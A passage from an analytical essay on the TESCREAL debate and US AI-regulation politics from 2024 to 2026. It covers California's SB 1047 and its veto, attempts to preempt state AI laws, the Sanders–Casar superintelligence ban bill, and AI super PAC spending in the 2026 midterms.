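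Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on this history. They want engineers to build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can design proper tests for a machine meant to do everything. A regulator could partly address this objection by approving a general model for one use at a time, but would still miss the uses nobody had thought of.

### What a label for both sides can explain

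In 2023, before the paper appeared, James Hughes, who had surveyed the Extropians' politics in 2002, replied to the TESCREAL thesis with Eli Sennesh, a researcher now at Vanderbilt University. They compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory and argued that each of the seven movements has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. They shared some of the objections to the billionaires but wanted a left-wing futurism. They returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The comparison to a conspiracy theory seems unfair, since public friendships and donations require no secret plan. Their point about progressive wings is harder to answer, and Hughes, a transhumanist who favours state regulation, is an example.

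In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan finds a limited use for the label. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. Brennan thinks it is a mistake, however, to treat everyone who accepts one of these ideas as if they accepted them all. Brennan goes too far in saying that Torres and the longtermists disagree only about facts. Whether to count future people is a question of values, and Bostrom's arithmetic showed that counting them can lengthen the delay worth accepting from one year to ten million.

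*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, traces the critics' talk of false utopias to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century, much as the critics had traced other people's ideas to their origins. Even if this history is right, it doesn't make the critics wrong, just as a connection to eugenics would not by itself make Yudkowsky or Verdon wrong about AI.

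The TESCREAL label may help explain why Andreessen and Yudkowsky both think AI matters more than almost anything else, though Fisher and Severini's term "transformationalists" covers that without a theory of ancestry. The label describes what the two have in common, so it doesn't explain why Andreessen calls delay a form of murder while Yudkowsky wants a treaty. Including Extropianism in the label might have helped, because the Extropians had a theory about control. But Brennan defines Extropianism as settling space and creating posthuman minds, which leaves that theory out.

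Torres's map would also look very different if it placed people by what they want done about AI. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which would put Torres near Yudkowsky and opposite e/acc. The word "accelerationism" is similarly misleading. *The No-Human Future*, a notice for an essay in *Aeon*, points out that it covers both people who dream of building a white state on the ruins of the current one and people who expect technology to bring near-paradise.

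F. M. Esfandiary's division between up-wingers and down-wingers predicts more, because it concerns how people respond to limits. Thomas, who considers himself a down-winger, uses it to describe the politics of Silicon Valley, and distinguishes e/acc from the longtermists who fear AI. He finds three themes in the transhumanism of the billionaires, who rank people by intelligence, hope to escape to private cities, bunkers or space, and use the vast scale of the future to make present suffering look small. Earlier groups in these circles also hoped to escape. The L5 Society promoted space colonies, and the Extropians planned ocean settlements.

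Thomas is less convincing about motives. He attributes e/acc's dismissal of AI risk to an "emotional revulsion" at government intervention, but Verdon has also given reasons, such as the number of experiments a machine would need. Verdon told Fridman that e/acc was "up versus down" rather than left or right. But Verdon was talking about the scale of civilisation, while Esfandiary had meant refusing to accept any human predicament as permanent, so the shared phrase is weak evidence that Esfandiary influenced e/acc.

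Thomas also draws on the political theorist Dan Zimmer, who traces both sides to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In Zimmer's account, up-wingers took from it the idea that minds process information, while down-wingers took the idea that the world is made up of connected, complex systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. But More and Verdon also appeal to complexity constantly. They conclude that officials should not try to steer a society they can't understand, whereas Thomas concludes that technologists should not try to remake one. It is hard to see how anyone who thinks the effects of a new rule are unforeseeable can be sure what a new kind of mind will do.

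## The arguments in AI law and elections, 2024–2026

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated the companies that train the largest AI models. Most of these companies are based in California. The bill made it a practical question whether officials can steer a technology whose effects nobody can foresee. Until then, opponents of restricting AI had argued mostly against essays and open letters.

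### California's SB 1047

The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan, publish a version of it and follow it;
- take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as mass deaths from an AI-designed weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage;
- be able to shut down every copy they controlled;
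- hire an outside auditor each year from 2026.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that the safeguards mostly meant having a policy, telling people what it was and sticking to it. Nobody would have needed a licence to train or release a model. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and Max More had preferred that kind of law to the precautionary principle. After amendments in August, the state could seek penalties only once a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. A libertarian could have accepted that limit fairly easily, but could hardly have accepted the compulsory plans and audits.

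Wiener got the idea for SB 1047 at San Francisco salons where "young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers" discussed AI, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill. Its backers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Much of the early writing on AI catastrophe came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, so the bill's supporters had at least as good a claim as its opponents to descend from the Extropians' list.

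Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, opposed the bill. The trade association CCIA (2024), whose members include Google and Meta, published a coalition letter warning that the bill would help "other countries to dominate the future of AI", and that those countries "may not play by the same rules". More made the same argument against disarming alone, but about hidden groups rather than foreign competitors. The argument works only if the rules cost companies enough to change which country leads in AI. A company that can spend $100 million training one model can afford to write a safety plan, so the more serious cost was the risk of a large lawsuit.

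The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta, called the bill's requirements "technically infeasible" in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It argued that willing companies would not know how to comply, whereas More had argued that bans fail because somebody will always break them. The Alliance had a point, since nobody has a reliable test for whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. But people who favour precaution would take that as a reason for more care.

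Opponents also relied on the burden of proof, sometimes by describing the bill as stricter than it was. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) said they had misdescribed several provisions, including the standard of safety, the meaning of perjury, the shutdown rule and the range of developers covered. Some critics feared that developers would have to shut down copies other people had downloaded, which would have made open models impossible. But the shutdown rule applied only to models that companies "directly control", as Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Max More had done something similar in 2005 when he attacked a version of the precautionary principle that nobody could satisfy.

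The Alliance warned that delay would slow innovation, weaken economic growth and even reduce progress on safety. This was a milder argument than the one in Andreessen's manifesto, which had described blocking life-saving AI as murder. Ageing and death, which had made More's case urgent, were ill-suited to a trade association's case before a state legislature.

The most important newer argument was that lawmakers should regulate what people do with AI. In its letter, the CCIA objected to "regulating the technology itself", and opponents told Fortune (2024) that developers might become liable for customers' changes to their models. The argument would still allow a good deal of regulation, such as rules for AI in hospitals, banks and schools. It is much weaker where the danger comes from the model itself. If anyone who downloads a model can use it to design a virus, a law against misuse will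 deter careful people, but it will punish only some of the others, and only after an attack.

Alliance for the Future, a small lobbying group founded in Washington in 2024 by people sympathetic to e/acc, also fought the bill. It hoped to do for AI roughly what the Extropians' Progress Action Coalition had hoped to do for biotechnology. Perry Metzger, reportedly an early participant in the Extropians' list, is sometimes named as the group's chairman, but this is unconfirmed. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists him among the bill's opponents only as a computer scientist. If he led the group, he would be the most direct personal link between the Extropians and the AI lobby. But companies with thousands of employees in California had more obvious influence over the state's politicians.

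Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which both houses had passed, on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) avoided most of the opponents' broader claims. He agreed with Senator Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, so it could burden harmless uses of large models and give the public "a false sense of security" about small ones. In a statement from his office, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

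Newsom was right that a cheap model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than an expensive chatbot, but that isn't a reason to leave expensive models unregulated. Governments inspect airliners even though small planes crash too. The veto doesn't show that the arguments against restriction had persuaded him. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The strongest public models still come from Californian companies, so the milder law has not caused the predicted loss of leadership, though SB 1047 would have required more.

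### Overriding the states

Other states were writing AI laws too, and companies warned that they would soon face fifty sets of rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz and several large technology companies supported the moratorium. Some of the people who asked for it had earlier rejected a six-month pause in training AI models.

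The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Republican governors objected, as did child safety campaigners and musicians who wanted protection from AI copies of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Many senators who favoured light regulation evidently did not want to stop their states from acting while Congress had no rules of its own.

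Three weeks later the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which argued that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy". It proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, but accepted their right to pass prudent ones. It also called for faster permits for data centres, support for open models, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips. An Extropian might have welcomed the faster permits and the support for open models. The rest amounted to an industrial strategy with the stated purpose of winning a race with China.

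In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order declaring that American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and directed other officials to look for broadband money they could withhold. Gizmodo notes that the order cited national and economic security. The order treated the freedom to innovate as a means to national victory, whereas More's proactionary principle began with that freedom as a right people held against the state.

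The order could not repeal any state law. A president can ask courts to strike one down and can attach conditions to some federal grants, but overriding state law generally takes an act of Congress. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were still legislating. New York had already adopted the RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes Colorado's law as the test case in the courts.

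In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in the House. Their draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The narrow scope and short term make the draft easier to defend than the ten-year moratorium. Congress could replace a three-year suspension with proper rules or let it lapse, so a mistake would be easy to reverse.

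By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law overriding state AI rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a 2 December debate among a Utah legislator, an industry representative and the privacy advocate Alan Butler. Butler runs EPIC, which fought the Clipper chip in the 1990s. EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override the states since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It opposed federal control over encryption and now defends states' power to regulate AI companies, in both cases to limit what powerful institutions can do to individuals.

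Hayek's ideas don't clearly favour either side. Fifty legislatures trying different rules would produce some of the knowledge that a central planner lacks, and other states could copy what worked. The founders of e/acc praised variety for the same reason. But a company usually releases one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state may in practice set the rule for everyone. The encryption controls had this effect when companies sold Americans the weak version they had built for export. A libertarian could therefore want the federal government to protect trade between the states, but would have more trouble defending a president who withholds unrelated grants to pressure them.

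### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The lawmakers introduced the bill later that month. Their own summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out its main parts:

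1. Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence.
2. All advanced AI development stops until a new federal department has written safety rules.
3. Afterwards, the department reviews advanced systems throughout their development.
4. Companies that break the law can lose their legal existence, and people can go to prison for up to 20 years.
5. The United States seeks a worldwide ban, using diplomacy and export controls.

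The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders is much closer to what Bill Joy wanted than SB 1047 was. Firms would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers would bear the entire burden of proof. Responding to those who prefer voluntary commitments, Casar said that letting companies set their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

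The bill defines superintelligence broadly, to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a machine that merely matches people artificial general intelligence and keep "superintelligence" for something far more capable. The bill would therefore ban machines much weaker than the one Yudkowsky expects to kill everyone.

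Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) found a worse drafting problem. The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor characteristic", defined as something that "could lead to" superintelligence. One listed characteristic is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors had announced that current models can automate research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems people already use. The penalties cover both reckless and deliberate violations.

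The libertarian magazine's headline objection was that the bill would punish people for what a future AI might do. This restates the principle that restrictions should wait for proof of harm, and is less convincing than the point about drafting. The law already forbids people from keeping plutonium at home, without waiting for them to build a bomb. Whether an AI system deserves similar treatment depends on how dangerous it is and whether inspectors can recognise it, and the phrase "could lead to" is too vague to help them much.

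Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Yudkowsky proposed building such a system in 1999. Reason reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with research. A narrow bill would therefore affect work the leading companies are doing now, although this faster improvement is not yet the runaway process that Yudkowsky expected and Robin Hanson doubted.

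President Trump made the rivalry argument, telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and condemning a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar said some people in the technology industry objected to a compulsory pause at home without an international deal. His bill would begin the pause before any such deal existed, so the objection has merit. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Chinese President Xi Jinping, who was in Washington on a state visit that week. If both countries stopped, neither would put itself at a disadvantage, though each would need to check that the other had stopped.

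Several of the bill's critics, unlike More, accepted that governments could and should slow AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, and wanted a federal AI agency. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, rejected a "permanent, unilateral ban". The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for an enforceable agreement with China, also wanted something more measured than the bill.

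The industry was also divided. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Cappelletti also describes Trump as resisting calls from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for more oversight. In the encryption dispute, companies had wanted fewer controls than the White House did, but now some AI executives were asking for more. The bill had little chance of passing because Republicans controlled Congress.

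### Leading the Future and the midterms

Opponents of state regulation had also entered electoral politics. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such groups as blocking state rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

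A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. His company gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that the money did not go to elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Their biggest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future disliked the act and campaigned against Bores, who finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group did not get a nominee who opposed such laws. Some of its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use, an issue unrelated to whether states should regulate AI.

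| Race in 2026 | What AI committees spent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's committees, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
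| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

The figures for New York and South Carolina are from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and the rest are from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Counts differ slightly between sources. Sledge gives $21.3 million for both sides of the Bores race, about $2 million less than the total of Stan's figures, and White puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million.

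Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped them in important races. Annie Andrews had nicknamed her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

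Headlines about a $250 million defeat for "crypto and AI" exaggerate the AI industry's part in it. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of that. AI committees spent $79 million across 68 seats. By White's count the morning after the vote, the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, including $64 million from cryptocurrency groups on the Ohio Senate race alone.

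In *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. This suggests that the swing to the Democrats mattered more in those races than a candidate's views on AI. Local votes give clearer evidence because voters answer a specific question. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. They were probably thinking more about electricity bills, water and noise than about superintelligence, but enough local refusals would still slow AI down. Data centres need land, power and permits, so they are easier to block than encryption software, which activists could carry abroad as printed books.

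The old arguments about dispersed knowledge and the burden of proof barely featured in the campaign. One advertisement in the Kansas Senate race promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

### Ideology or interest?

Marc Andreessen believes that restricting AI causes deaths, and he also invests in AI companies. His donation to Leading the Future can't show which mattered more, because either is a reason to donate. The two motives are easier to tell apart on questions where they would lead a donor to support different policies.

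| Motive | Export controls on chips | Subsidies | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian principle | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| Maximum speed | Oppose | Support | Support |
| Beating China | Support | Support | Depends on who gains |
| Selling chips | Oppose | Support | Support |
| Selling access to closed models | Support, if they hold back rivals | Support | Oppose |
| Investing in start-ups | Little at stake | Support | Support |

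Views on subsidies are better evidence of a person's motives than support for open models, which anyone can download and change. A libertarian and a start-up investor both have reason to favour open models, but only the libertarian has a reason to oppose subsidies. The Extropians wrote as if they would refuse state help as well as state control.

Few of the companies pass that test. In its March 2025 submission for the Action Plan, OpenAI asked for the "freedom to innovate" and protection from state laws. It also asked for federal help with infrastructure and for measures to limit the spread of Chinese AI. A company that sells closed models, or that sincerely wants America to beat China, might ask for all of this, but one that objects to government power would not. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued against many of the export controls. Andreessen Horowitz supports open models and has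 asked for publicly funded computing that start-ups could use.

The AI Alliance warned in a later statement on SB 1047 that the bill would burden open-source developers and make people more dependent on proprietary systems. Meta, one of the coalition's founders, was then giving away its best models. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. He mentioned safety, a real reason, but by then Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on a race to superintelligence and had more to lose by giving the results away.

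The motives of those who support regulation deserve the same scrutiny. Anthropic strongly supports export controls, which fit its worries about catastrophe but also its commercial interests, since it sells closed models and has Chinese competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that would damage start-ups. That is possible, although the laws Anthropic supports mostly exempt small developers and would bind Anthropic itself. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for a committee that mainly supports AI regulation, although most of the cryptocurrency industry's political spending went to candidates expected to regulate lightly.

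This comparison suggests that libertarian principle explains little of what the largest companies want from Washington. Principle better explains Reason's position, since the magazine doesn't sell AI models. People easily come to believe what benefits them, so the comparison doesn't show what Andreessen or Amodei privately thinks.

### Accelerating with the state

Most early Extropians wanted less government, but the people trying to speed up AI in 2026 rely on the state for power lines, land, military contracts and trade deals. In August 2025 the Trump administration bought a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, which an early Extropian would probably have called central planning.

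Accelerationists can answer that building a vast power supply requires dealing with governments, which control the permits. That is a fair point about permits, but it doesn't justify public ownership or threats to the states. The L5 Society, which wanted federal money for solar power satellites and opposed the Moon Treaty, is a closer precedent than the Extropians.

Officials have also turned on effective altruists, whom e/acc had mocked since 2022. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and declared it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms connected to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the label in court. In his reply to Joy, More had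 accepted giving up particular uses of a technology as long as the decision was voluntary. Anthropic had made such a decision, and the government was now punishing the company for it.
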